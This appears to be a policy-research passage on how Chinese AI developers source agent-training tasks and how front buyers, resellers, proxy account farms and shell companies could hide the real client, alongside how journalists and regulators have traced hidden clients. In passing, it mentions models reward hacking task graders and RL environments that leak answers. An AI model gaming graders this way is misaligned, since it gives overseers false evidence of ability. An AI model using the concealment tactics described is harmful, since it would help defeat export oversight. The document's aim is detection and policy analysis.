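The sales may also matter less to Chinese developers than the American debate suggests. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring of 2026. In notes quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), a digest of AI news, he wrote that the data they bought was often disappointing and that they tended to do better by making their own environments. Their researchers spent a good deal of time on this work, and the bigger companies, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, had internal teams to help. tomwong001 gives the same account in very similar words, so it is probably repeating Lambert's observation and should not count as separate evidence. The developers may not have told a foreign visitor about everything they buy.

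Dagher draws the opposite conclusion from the same trip. Lambert was struck that China had "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one, and Dagher infers that Chinese developers depend on American vendors. That follows only if Chinese developers can't do the work themselves, and Lambert's notes suggest that they often can. The reports that they buy from vendors and the reports that they work in-house can both be true, since American developers also do both.

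DeepSeek obtained many of its training tasks without a vendor. For its V3.2 model, it used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the website where programmers share code, according to Kourabi and Patel. GitHub projects include records of past bugs, the repairs, and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, so a program can automatically turn them into tasks with graders. Buying that many tasks from a vendor at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. The method works much less well for office jobs such as accounting, where people don't publish their mistakes with tests for the corrections.

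Chinese developers have started to recruit professionals themselves for those jobs. Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay 100 to 500 yuan a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Teachers, engineers, architects and others show a model how they would draft legal advice, judge a company's profitability or hand work to a software agent. Because the developer recruits them directly, there are no invoices from an outside seller to find, but many professionals know what they were asked to do.

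China's own data vendors have also grown quickly since Lambert's visit. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly in talks to invest in UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its founder, Li Kuan, used to train models and prepare training material for Alibaba's Qwen. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that domestic vendors supply leading Chinese developers with RL environments, many of them unreliable. They hope to be hired to check such environments, so they have an interest in the problem, but they give an example that others can verify. Xiaomi published the environments for its MiMo v2.6 model, and two-thirds of them leaked the answer through the code's change history.

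The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of getting training data another way, by using fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and reproduce their abilities. A developer that does this sends no specification to anyone. A complete search of American vendors' records might find the environments that Mercor reportedly sold to Alibaba, but it would miss this copying, the work done through Siriser and Xpert, and all 24,667 of DeepSeek's tasks.

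## How an intermediary could conceal an agent-training order

There is no publicly documented case of an agent-training order placed by a front buyer, a company that orders in its own name for an undisclosed client. EconoTimes's summary of sales to Chinese developers names the developer in each case. The evidence on whether an intermediary could hide such an order therefore has to come from how the orders work and from other parts of the AI industry where companies have hidden who was buying chips or access to models.

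An investigator would probably start with the vendor's records, including the contract, specification, invoices and delivery log. These can lack the end client's name, the order's purpose or its total volume. Without the name, she can tell that somebody is training an office agent, but not who. Without the purpose, she can see that Alder, the invented developer, bought a lot of spreadsheets, but not that they were for training an agent, since a maker of accounting software might want them too. Without the total volume, a large training effort can look like a trial purchase.

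The table shows what would remain in the vendor's records under four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Client's name | Purpose | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front buyer places the order | Missing | Visible | Visible |
| Someone resells an off-the-shelf package | Missing | Partly visible, since the final user wrote no specification | Missing, since one sale can supply several users |
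| The client spreads one order over several vendors | Visible | Visible | Missing, since each vendor sees only its share |
| The client writes a very general specification | Visible | Unclear | Visible |

### A front buyer

Suppose a trading company called Birch, also invented, orders Alder's 2,000 spreadsheet tasks with graders. At $500 a task, which is within the usual range, the order costs $1 million. The contract, invoice and delivery log all correctly name Birch as the vendor's customer, so an auditor who compares the three records will find nothing wrong.

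People at Alder and Birch still know who the tasks are for. Alder's bank has a record of the payment to Birch, and Birch's bank has a record of a similar sum going to the vendor. The vendor's staff may also be suspicious, since a trading company has no obvious use for tasks that are only useful for training or testing a model.

Alder has to pay Birch a fee, and it loses time because every question from the vendor passes through Birch. It also needs a second contract to transfer the tasks from Birch, and that contract includes Alder's name, which the first one leaves out. Without the second contract, Birch owns the tasks and could sell them to someone else.

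A subsidiary acts as a front buyer only if the seller doesn't know who owns it. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sellers knew about the Chinese parent companies, although someone who saw only a Singapore address might not have.

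### Resale of a package

When a buyer resells a vendor's off-the-shelf package, the vendor's records show only that first buyer. A copy of an accounting program with 500 graded tasks is clearly suited to agent training. But the final user had no part in designing the package, so the sale reveals nothing about that user's model or plans. A single invoice may cover one final user or ten, and only the reseller and its customers know who they are.

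This costs less than custom work, but Alder can't ask for tasks that target its model's weaknesses, and its competitors may own the same tasks. Huxiu describes Chinese data companies selling "sprint packs" from a common source to developers who want better benchmark scores. A buyer who deals with several resellers could easily pay twice for much the same tasks.

Even well-known ready-made tasks have faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software-repair tasks, and Huxiu reports that a check of 138 of them found substantial problems in 82 (59.4 per cent). A direct customer can ask the maker to fix such problems, but someone who got the package second-hand has to fix them alone.

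### Several vendors

If Alder orders 500 tasks from each of four vendors in its own name, every vendor knows the client and the purpose, but none has a record of all 2,000 tasks. Alder's accounts show the total. A regulator with all four vendors' records could also add it up in minutes.

Several small orders are not suspicious in themselves, since developers such as Anthropic buy from many vendors and may have ordinary reasons to, such as comparing suppliers. But a reporting rule that covered only orders above 1,000 tasks would miss all four of Alder's orders unless it added up each buyer's orders.

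Alder would have to negotiate four contracts and check four sets of graders. Vendors that can't see each other's work may also produce near-duplicates, and four companies would know Alder's name instead of one. If each order came from a different front buyer, the vendors wouldn't know Alder's name, and the regulator couldn't tell that the four orders belonged together, so it couldn't add up their volume.

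### A general specification

Alder could ask for "spreadsheet exercises with answer keys" without mentioning agents. The contract would show who bought the exercises and how many, but a textbook publisher might order the same thing. Only Alder's staff would know the purpose for certain, though a vendor that mostly sells agent tasks would probably guess it.

The exercises would also be less useful for training. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a range of difficulty, with some tasks the model never solves yet and others it solves 5 or 30 per cent of the time. They might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. They also wanted tasks that draw on shared skills, so practice on one helps with another. A vendor can't meet these requirements unless it knows that a model will attempt the tasks and roughly how well it does on them. Alder could buy plain exercises,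 write the graders and adjust the difficulty itself, but that is much of the work it wanted to pay someone else to do.

### More tiers, more traces

A small model with invented numbers shows why a longer chain doesn't always hide an order better.

Suppose each tier passes on the client's name with probability p. With n tiers, the name reaches the worker at the bottom with probability p^n. If p is 0.7 and there are three tiers, the worker learns the name about one time in three (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34).

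Each tier also leaves traces, such as another contract and another payment. Suppose there are k traces, and each one independently reveals the client to an outsider with probability q. The order stays hidden only if no trace reveals the client, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − q)^k. In the table, q is 0.1 and each tier leaves two traces.

| Tiers | Chance that the worker learns the name | Traces | Chance that an outsider exposes the order |
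|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.65 |

On these numbers, a long chain keeps the workers ignorant but makes it more likely that a journalist or regulator finds the client.

The result depends heavily on each company deciding independently whether to pass on the client's name, and often they don't. A single confidentiality clause may bind every company in the chain. Suppose 70 per cent of clients let everyone use their name and 30 per cent forbid it. Each tier still passes on the name 70 per cent of the time on average, but the worker learns it 70 per cent of the time too, however many tiers there are. One company withholding the name is also enough to keep it from workers, as happened at first with Sama's labellers for OpenAI.

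The traces can also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that anyone investigates, and if someone does, each trace has a 0.5 chance of revealing the client. Each trace still has an overall chance of 0.1, but the probability that six traces expose the order is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^6), or just under 0.20, compared with 0.47 if the traces were independent. More traces can't raise it above 0.2, the chance that anyone investigates.

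The formula sometimes gives too low a figure. For example, a leaked task that doesn't name the client and an invoice that doesn't describe the work may each be useless alone but identify the client together.

Extra tiers can also weaken the traces. A worker who never learned the client's name can't leak it, and an intermediary's bank records may be in a country that won't share them. If adding a third tier cut q from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance of exposure would be 0.26, lower than the 0.34 for two tiers. So whether someone investigates, and which records they can get, matters more than how many companies are in the chain.

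### Resellers of access to AI models

The leading American models are not officially available in mainland China, and many developers there use them through intermediaries. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises ChinaTalk's research on this trade. Account farms open accounts in bulk, and other businesses supply phone numbers or false identities. A proxy server then passes each customer's requests to the American developer through one of the accounts. Customers can reportedly get Claude for as little as a tenth of the usual price.

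The American developer sees an account holder who is not the real user, much as a vendor would see Birch instead of Alder. Anthropic still detected more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of being behind them. Roughly 670 exchanges per account might look ordinary in any one account, but all the accounts were with Anthropic, which could search for patterns across them. The volume of a data order is easier to hide in this respect, because if a developer splits the order among four vendors, no vendor can search across all of it.

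The intermediaries also cheat their customers. Researchers at CISPA, a German computer security centre, tested what a proxy sold as "Gemini-2.5" on medical questions. It answered 37 per cent correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's own service. Proxy operators also record customers' requests and sell them. A front buyer could similarly keep a copy of Alder's tasks and sell it to a competitor, and Alder couldn't complain publicly without revealing that it was the client.

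Some of these resellers are large enough to be useful to an investigator. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes several, including Chatfire, a wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Its records could reveal far more than those of any single smaller reseller. Investigators could also trace payments. According to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), cryptocurrency helps this market operate, and cryptocurrency payments leave a record. Chainalysis sells software that traces them, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

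### Data centres abroad

American rules bar exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but they have let companies elsewhere buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train some of their latest models in Singaporean and Malaysian data centres that belong to non-Chinese operators. Purchase records therefore don't show who uses the chips. But the operator knows who its customer is, and the customer has no legal need to hide.

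An order that is too large for an intermediary's size can reveal that the intermediary is buying for somebody else. ByteDance reportedly used Aolani Cloud to get access to about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had owned before. A data order is much less conspicuous, because a trading company could spend $1 million on tasks without doing anything unusual for its size.

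Even a government that knows the buyer's name may not know who will use the goods. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) looks at Chinese companies that the United States cleared to buy Nvidia chips. One of them, New Matrix, gives its address as a building in a Beijing industrial park, but a company directory there doesn't list it. Ownership records can provide leads. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, uses corporate records to connect a major Nvidia customer, through a web of companies, with past Chinese state investment. But an investor's name doesn't show who runs a model on the chips.

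Developers can also buy before a restriction arrives. Chinese AI companies hurried to reserve Nvidia capacity in November because they feared that Washington would limit their remote access, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Earlier, DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest export bans, according to TechSpot. A developer that expected limits on agent training could likewise stock up on environments in its own name without breaking any rule.

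### Shell companies in the chip trade

Front buyers are common in chip smuggling, where the sale itself is illegal. In February 2025, police in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people in a case about servers with Nvidia chips. A shell company called Luxuriate Your Life had served as the false end user, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. American prosecutors later accused four people of using a Florida property company, Janford Realtor, to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The scheme's funding included $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. In another case, ALX Solutions allegedly sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia and was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China that were not the stated end users.

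The closest parallel to an agent-training order is an order for custom chips. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly three million chiplets (components of a processor) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It presented them as its own products, then diverted them to Huawei, which was under a strict American export ban. TSMC knew the order's size and detailed specification, but Sophgo was a real chip designer that could plausibly have wanted the chiplets for itself. In October 2024, researchers found the chiplet inside one of Huawei's AI processors.

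Sophgo is a harder case for an investigator than Birch, because a trading company that orders agent tasks looks odd, but a small AI company might well want them for itself. So the vendor could know exactly what it was making and still be wrong about who would use it.

The committee wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to emphasise smuggling. Several of its examples are charges that haven't been proven in court. All the examples are of smuggling that was discovered, so they can't show how often smugglers succeed. Some schemes apparently grew very large before anyone stopped them. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

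### What changes when the goods are data

Smugglers have to move chips across borders, which gives investigators shipments, customs forms and warehouses to examine. In one American case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and declared them as adapters. Birch could send Alder a folder of tasks over the internet, so there would be no warehouse or customs form to examine.

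In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors. A company that secretly passed on copies of training data would not need dummies, because it would still have every original file when an auditor came to check.

A developer could buy stolen training material instead of ordering it from a vendor. On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and video interviews with experts. ChinaTalk reports that the data was then available to buy, though it is unclear how much of it was useful for training agents. A developer that bought stolen environments would not appear in the vendor's sales records, but the theft might prompt the vendor to look for copies.

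However, tasks become less useful as the model improves. Once Alder's agent can solve most of its spreadsheet tasks, Alder needs harder ones. A hidden copy of one package would help for a while, but to keep getting tasks that suit the changing model, Alder would have to build them itself or keep in touch with a vendor, directly or through Birch.

### Why a custom order is hard to hide

Custom tasks rarely work the first time. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking. In each round, someone runs a model on the tasks, looks at how it cheated, and explains what to fix. Birch would have to pass these results from Alder to the vendor. The results would show how capable Alder's model was, and an experienced vendor might know that only a few companies had a model that good. Alder could ask the vendor to test the tasks on a public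 model instead, but the tasks might then be too easy or too hard for Alder's model.

The buyer could also judge quality by training a model with and without a vendor's data and comparing the results. Chinese developers do this and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help, according to Huxiu. Alder could run this experiment without talking to the vendor, which would make second-hand packages less risky. But Alder would have less power over the vendor if the data turned out to be bad, because a vendor has more to lose by disappointing a famous developer than by disappointing an unknown trading company.

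A front buyer also can't hide unusual technical requirements, such as the sandbox frameworks that Anthropic is thought to prescribe. This clue is weaker when the order uses a standard format, such as Docker containers or the lighter software library behind Prime Intellect's hub. Alder could order tasks in a common format, but its engineers would then have to convert them and fix whatever broke.

Buying exclusive rights would make the order harder to conceal. If Alder's tasks cost $1 million without exclusive rights, they would cost $4 million to $5 million with them. A trading company that paid the difference to keep office tasks away from AI developers would look very much as if it were acting for one. But without exclusive rights, the vendor could sell the same tasks to Alder's competitors.

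The payments are also hard to avoid, because a vendor has salaries to pay. In the Janford and ALX cases, prosecutors described money coming from China. A vendor's total revenue is a less reliable clue. Huxiu reports that some Chinese data companies have counted betting turnover as revenue, so a gap between a company's sales and its known orders doesn't necessarily mean it has a secret client.

Dagher argues that sales of training data would be fairly easy to police because vendors serve "only a handful of well-known customers". The argument is persuasive for the big vendors and for difficult custom work, where an unfamiliar buyer with very advanced requirements would stand out. It is weaker for the dozens of small environment companies, some of which might accept a new $1 million customer without asking many questions. Unfamiliar buyers may also become more common if vendors such as Mercor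 expand in Asia.

Front buyers appeared in the markets for chips and model access where governments or sellers had shut Chinese customers out. Data vendors have mostly kept selling to Chinese customers, so the lack of a known front buyer in the data market is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the law barred it from training agents. Such a developer might make all its own tasks instead of ordering them, which would leave no vendor whose records could expose it. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

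## How hidden clients have been identified

Reporters, researchers and workers have identified several clients that data vendors kept secret. None of these clients is known to have used a front buyer, so the investigators had to overcome secrecy but not a false name on the order.

### Leaked documents

Perrigo linked OpenAI to Sama through the two companies' internal documents. He checked the documents against interviews with employees, then asked both companies for comment. A contract is strong evidence because it names both parties, and an invoice suggests that the work took place. One billing document listed 1,400 images, and OpenAI confirmed receiving that number.

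Leaked documents can still leave a lot out. One records a labeller's question to OpenAI's researchers but no answer, and Perrigo could not tell whether OpenAI had hired other firms for the same project. Finding out how much data OpenAI had bought would have required documents from every vendor it used.

Perrigo's article appeared 14 months after OpenAI sent its first batch of text, when the work was long over.

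A leak can also happen while the work is under way. OpenAI was still hiring contractors for Project Lily when Cox described it in September 2026. He quoted none of the leaked prompts, to protect his sources. In the article, he also asked other people who review prompts for OpenAI or Anthropic to contact him, so one leak may lead to more. Anthropic confirmed to him that it uses human reviewers too.

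Sometimes a vendor reveals its clients by leaving its own documents exposed. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 documents totaling thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could edit some of the files, which makes them weaker evidence than a signed contract. Before relying on a client's name in one of these files, a reporter should check its editing history or ask the client to confirm the work.

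### Public contracts and information requests

Government contracts name the buyer, so the reporters on the Appen story could see that the client was the military. They still had to find out what it wanted the data for and who had produced it.

They compared the contracts with other documents. For example, budget papers from 2015 showed that the US Air Force wanted to improve audio analysis on its Rivet Joint spy planes, which fits with Appen's sale of language data for a project connected with the plane. Their information requests to the military produced little except 720 blacked-out pages. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which has three of the planes, declined to comment, according to the Pulitzer Center.

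The contracts dated from 2005 to 2020 and the story came out in February 2026, about 6 to 20 years later. The delay probably had more to do with how long it took anyone to compare military contracts with the work of Somali speakers in Kenya than with how hard the search was.

The usual mistake with this method is to link a contract to particular workers only because both involve the same vendor and language. Some people who retold the reporters' story made this mistake, though the reporters themselves did not.

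When an agency refuses to release records, a reporter may be able to get them from another body that holds them. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to give Gabriel Geiger's team at Lighthouse Reports data about its fraud-detection algorithms. The team tested the agency by asking for figures from its own annual reports, and it withheld those too. The team then found a supervisory body that had already studied the algorithms and requested the data there, according to GIJN. A reporter could try the same with military contracts if an auditor had already collected the records and was more willing to release them.

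### What workers post online

Gig workers have no office colleagues to ask for help, so many ask strangers online. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used these conversations to identify two Russian facial-recognition companies, NTechLab and Tevian, as clients that had ordered tasks through Toloka.

The Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024) explains how the reporters searched YouTube, Reddit and Facebook for "Toloka" and looked through the results for tasks from the two companies. For each task, they recorded the client, the description, the posting date and the poster's apparent location in a spreadsheet. They also wrote to hundreds of workers, a few of whom agreed to talk.

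The dates mattered most, because the European Union had sanctioned both companies in July 2023. A video's upload date shows only that the task is no newer than the video. But two workers posted recordings of the same NTechLab task within a day of each other that September, and one worker's phone briefly showed news headlines from 4 September. This was good evidence that the work continued after the sanctions.

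The reporting took about four months in total, spread over a longer period. The EU announced its sanctions while the reporters were investigating, at least eight months before they published in March 2024. Workers had been doing tasks for the two companies since 2019.

Screenshots are poor evidence of how much work a client commissioned, because they show only what workers chose to post. Yandex's Russian company said the two clients' tasks were "immaterial" in number and value, and the reporters could not have disproved this from the spreadsheet. A company's name in a screenshot also doesn't establish its legal position. Toloka had companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Russia, and Switzerland did not apply these particular sanctions, so the reporters had to ask several specialists whether anyone had broken the law.

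The reporters were also lucky that Toloka displayed the client's name. Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name, so the same search there would have turned up task descriptions but left them guessing who had ordered the work.

### Job advertisements

Marché Arends and Kathryn Cleary began collecting job advertisements because Mindrift, a Toloka brand, seemed to advertise far more work than it had. Mindrift posted hundreds of jobs a day on LinkedIn, while people who had already joined told Arends they had waited months for a first task.

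GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* is the two reporters' own account of their method. They first copied the advertisements with a commercial tool, until LinkedIn sent warnings. They then found that the "apply" button led to Workable, a recruitment site where each advertisement had its own identification number, and collected the postings from there daily. Neither was an experienced data journalist. Cleary, who had never written code, used ChatGPT to learn how to analyse the results, and the Pulitzer Center's data team checked the scripts.

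The final set of 5,770 postings had only 238 different job titles. Grouping postings with identical requirements and descriptions left 144 groups, with an average of about 40 postings each. Mindrift often took a job down and reposted it with little or no change.

Arends and Cleary think that the advertising was partly aimed at clients, because a vendor that always seems to be hiring looks ready for a large order. Mindrift's blog describes its pool of waiting workers as central to its business. The data showed how Mindrift recruited but did not include the names of any clients. An investigator who assumed that each of the 5,770 postings was a separate job would have badly overestimated Mindrift's orders.

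The reporters first tried grouping the job titles by hand, but that involved too much interpretation and hid similarities between the roles. They began in late 2024, spent nearly eight months unsure whether the patterns would hold, and published about six months after that.

A developer's own job advertisements can reveal more because they name the developer. In an article for Epoch AI, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) looked at vacancies at six Chinese developers and found that five were hiring for work on coding or coding agents. DeepSeek was advertising for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer". A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and keep working through a long task. The data came from a single day, 23 June 2026.

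Companies usually advertise for staff before the work begins, so job postings could give an earlier warning than invoices. But they show only what a developer intends. Someone reading DeepSeek's advertisement couldn't tell whether the company planned to spend $100,000 or $100 million on agents, or whether it would buy anything from a vendor.

### Workers' requests for their own files

European data-protection law lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) tested whether African workers could use that right against outsourcing firms with a presence in Europe. Their co-authors include Mathenge and Okinyi, who had worked on OpenAI's text at Sama.

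Three people in Kenya sent requests to Teleperformance, which is headquartered in Paris, and two in Nigeria sent requests to Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands. The workers found out whom to write to, listed the data they knew their employer had collected, and wrote the requests with help from a data-protection officer. They followed up as many as three times when the answers were incomplete, and documented each step so that others could repeat it. A sociologist then went through each worker's files with them.

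Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied and the European regulation did not. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link. It also sent all three workers a link to a site with their payslips, but two could no longer log in, and the third could log in but couldn't download anything. Sama sent much fuller files, though one worker's secrecy agreement was missing its second page, which contained 8 of its 17 clauses. The worker had to ask again to get it.

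Four of the five eventually received a contract or letter of appointment. These documents described the work so vaguely that an investigator who took them at face value would have thought the workers staffed a call centre. Teleperformance called its content moderators customer service representatives in their contracts. In one document, Sama asked the worker to "resolve inquiries empathetically" and never used the words "content moderation".

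The study was about working conditions, and nothing it quotes from the contracts names a client. One possible lead is the label "GPL8", which appears on several of Sama's files, including a contract extension and a training programme. The paper does not explain the label, and it may be only a form number. If it were a project code, someone with Sama's invoices could look for it there.

The right of access also lets people ask who has received their data. Meta's system tracked when Grace, the Sama employee in Nairobi, took breaks, so a complete answer to a request from her should mention Meta. It wouldn't mention a client that received only finished labels with no names attached.

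The exchanges lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, which is fast for this method. According to noyb (2025), the Austrian authority took at least five and a half years to order YouTube to answer properly in another case, and the information YouTube had withheld included the recipients of the data. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* found that companies had failed to answer 83.5 per cent of 121 access requests properly. noyb took the requests from its own cases, which probably overrepresent bad answers.

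American vendors may be harder to reach. EconoTimes reports that the complaints noyb filed against Scale AI on 27 October 2026 also concern unanswered data requests. In *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Rijo (2026) asks whether regulators in four countries will fine a company with no base in the EU.

### Company accounts

A listed vendor generally has to tell its investors if one customer supplies a large part of its revenue, though it can often leave out the customer's name. An investigator can look for such a customer in the annual report and try to identify it from other news, such as a lost contract followed by a fall in sales. Appen's dependence on Google for roughly 30 per cent of its revenue became well known because Google left and Appen had to explain the loss.

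Guessing the customer is risky when the accounts give only a percentage, because it could plausibly be either of two big developers. Accounts also come out late, so an order from January may first show up in an annual report published about 14 months later.

The main problem with using company accounts to detect agent training is that the orders can be too small to appear in them. Companies usually have to mention a customer only if it accounts for at least a tenth of revenue. Mercor took in $614 million in half a year, so a customer would have to spend around $120 million a year to qualify. Alder's hypothetical order is only $1 million. That could be a tenth of a small startup's revenue, but most small startups are private and publish no accounts.

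Developers' accounts don't help identify hidden clients, because their revenue figures cover a developer's customers and not its vendors. For example, the financial reports that Wu and colleagues cite show that MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China and Z.ai earned 9.8 per cent.

### Would these delays be acceptable?

| Client | What identified it | Time from first known work to publication | The work by then |
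|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Sama | Leaked documents | 14 months | Over for ten months |
| OpenAI, Project Lily | Leaked documents | Unknown | Still going on |
| NTechLab and Tevian, at Toloka | Workers' posts and videos | About five years | Last dated task almost seven months old |
| US military agencies, at Appen | Contracts | About 6 to 20 years | Latest known contract more than five years old |

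These figures run from the start of the work, so they include the time before anyone began to look. The Toloka investigation itself took only about four months. A regulator that monitored vendors continuously could presumably identify clients sooner than a reporter who came across the story by chance.

Still, an agent-training order can be completed, and the agent trained, before an investigation names the client. Alder's vendor might deliver the 2,000 tasks in three months, and Alder might train its agent on them for another three. If the investigation took as long as it did for Sama, Alder's name would come out eight months after the training ended. By then, if Alder had placed a similar order every quarter, the vendor would have finished four and be working on the fifth.

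A regulator that wanted to stop the training would have to identify Alder within about six months. Project Lily is the only case in the table in which the client was named while the work was demonstrably still under way, and the name came from a reporter with good sources rather than a routine check.

If the aim were to punish the developer afterwards, a longer delay might be acceptable as long as the evidence survived. Teleperformance told one former worker that it deletes training records, access logs and several other kinds of data 12 or 20 months after an employee's account becomes inactive. It keeps basic employment data for five years, as Kenyan law requires. Some of the useful records might be gone after a delay like the one at Sama, and nearly all of them might be gone after a delay like the one at Appen.

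The secrecy agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama bind workers for five years after they leave and let the company ask a court to stop them from talking.

Punishment also comes too late to undo the training. It is useful mostly for deterring other developers, which works only if they think they are likely to be caught.

### The cases nobody knows about

The known cases can't show how likely a hidden client is to be identified, because nobody knows how many hidden clients there are. If investigators had identified five, the detection rate would be 50 per cent if there were ten in total but 1 per cent if there were 500, and the five published stories would look the same either way.

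The delays have a similar bias. If a client placed an order in 2024 and isn't identified until 2040, the case can't appear in the table before then. Known cases therefore overrepresent quick discoveries, and the true average delay is probably longer than the average in the table.

Reporters also choose which cases to investigate. OpenAI's order involved descriptions of child abuse, NTechLab's software helped the police find protesters, and Appen's customer was an army. Such stories attract journalists and give workers a reason to talk. An agent-training order for two thousand spreadsheet tasks would upset hardly anyone, so it might stay hidden longer than a more disturbing order of the same size.

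Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two searches. If one team identified 20 hidden clients, another team working independently identified 15, and five names were on both lists, the estimate would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. But two teams of reporters would probably both find the clients that were easiest to identify, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

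A regulator could get a better answer by placing 50 test orders through front buyers, with the developers' consent, and counting how many its own investigators traced within six months. It would know the total because it had placed the orders itself.

### Which methods would work for agent training

Leaked documents would probably still be the best way to identify the client behind agent-training work. Orders for this work have contracts, specifications and invoices like any others, and the specification would also show what the work was for.

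Fewer people may be in a position to leak a client's name at environment companies, most of which have fewer than 20 employees. If each person on a project independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of contacting a reporter in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent for 1,000 gig workers and 1.5 per cent for a team of 15. This overstates the difference, because most gig workers have never heard the client's name, while everyone in a team of 15 might know it.

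Well-paid specialists sometimes talk to journalists. People whom Uber had recruited to train AI showed company emails to Business Insider, in a story summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One had signed up for a job at $150 an hour and never received any hours. But they complained about scheduling and dismissals, and a small team content with its pay and treatment would have less reason to contact a journalist.

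Searching workers' posts would work only for jobs that are still sent out to a large crowd of workers. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, some of whom presumably discuss their tasks somewhere, and a screenshot of a simulated accounting program would show fairly clearly what the work was for. It would show the client only if the platform displayed the client's name. Fifteen engineers in one office can ask one another for help, so they have no need to post anything.

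Job advertisements should also work well for finding out who is building agents or selling tasks for them. A vendor that suddenly advertises for accountants to write graded exercises has probably received an order for them or expects one. But advertisements are easy to reword. If the law restricted agent training, DeepSeek could advertise for a "software engineer" and wait until the interview to describe the actual work.

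Public contracts would help only where a government was the buyer. Access requests would help only if the people making the tasks knew about the right of access and it applied to the vendor, and even then the response might include a contract that doesn't name the client. Published company accounts would reveal almost no clients, because the orders are too small and most of the vendors are private.

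A front buyer would weaken even the best of these methods. If someone at the vendor leaked the contract for Alder's tasks, it would name Birch, the trading company. The reporter would then need a second leak from Birch, Alder or one of their banks.

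## What the law makes buyers and vendors disclose

A regulator could learn the client's name without a leak if the law required someone to disclose it. Several laws and one well-known voluntary scheme already address disclosure about data work or training data. They apply to different companies, and disclosure stops at a different tier of the subcontracting chain in each.

### What developers volunteer

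Developers can earn credit for naming their data vendors even where no law requires it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information, at one point each. One item is the developer's five largest sources, by volume, of new human-made data. The scoring notes give Scale AI as an example of a source, so a developer can't earn the point by saying only that people made the data.

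According to the *Amazon Transparency Report*, which Stanford CRFM published with its Index scores, Amazon explained that it uses human data to teach its models what people prefer and to test them for weaknesses. It did not name the source of that data and scored zero for that. It also scored zero for disclosing the instructions it gives data workers, and for disclosing their pay, location and protections. Google got the same three zeros, and Meta also refused to name its suppliers. All three agreed to fill in the questionnaire, but Microsoft and Nvidia, the other two developers whose vendors Silva mapped for SOMO, declined to take part.

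The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may be because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter. But only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Developers disclosed least about the data, computing and other inputs that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points in that category. Nine of the 13 developers said who provided their computing, so they are more willing to name their computing providers than to say who made their data.

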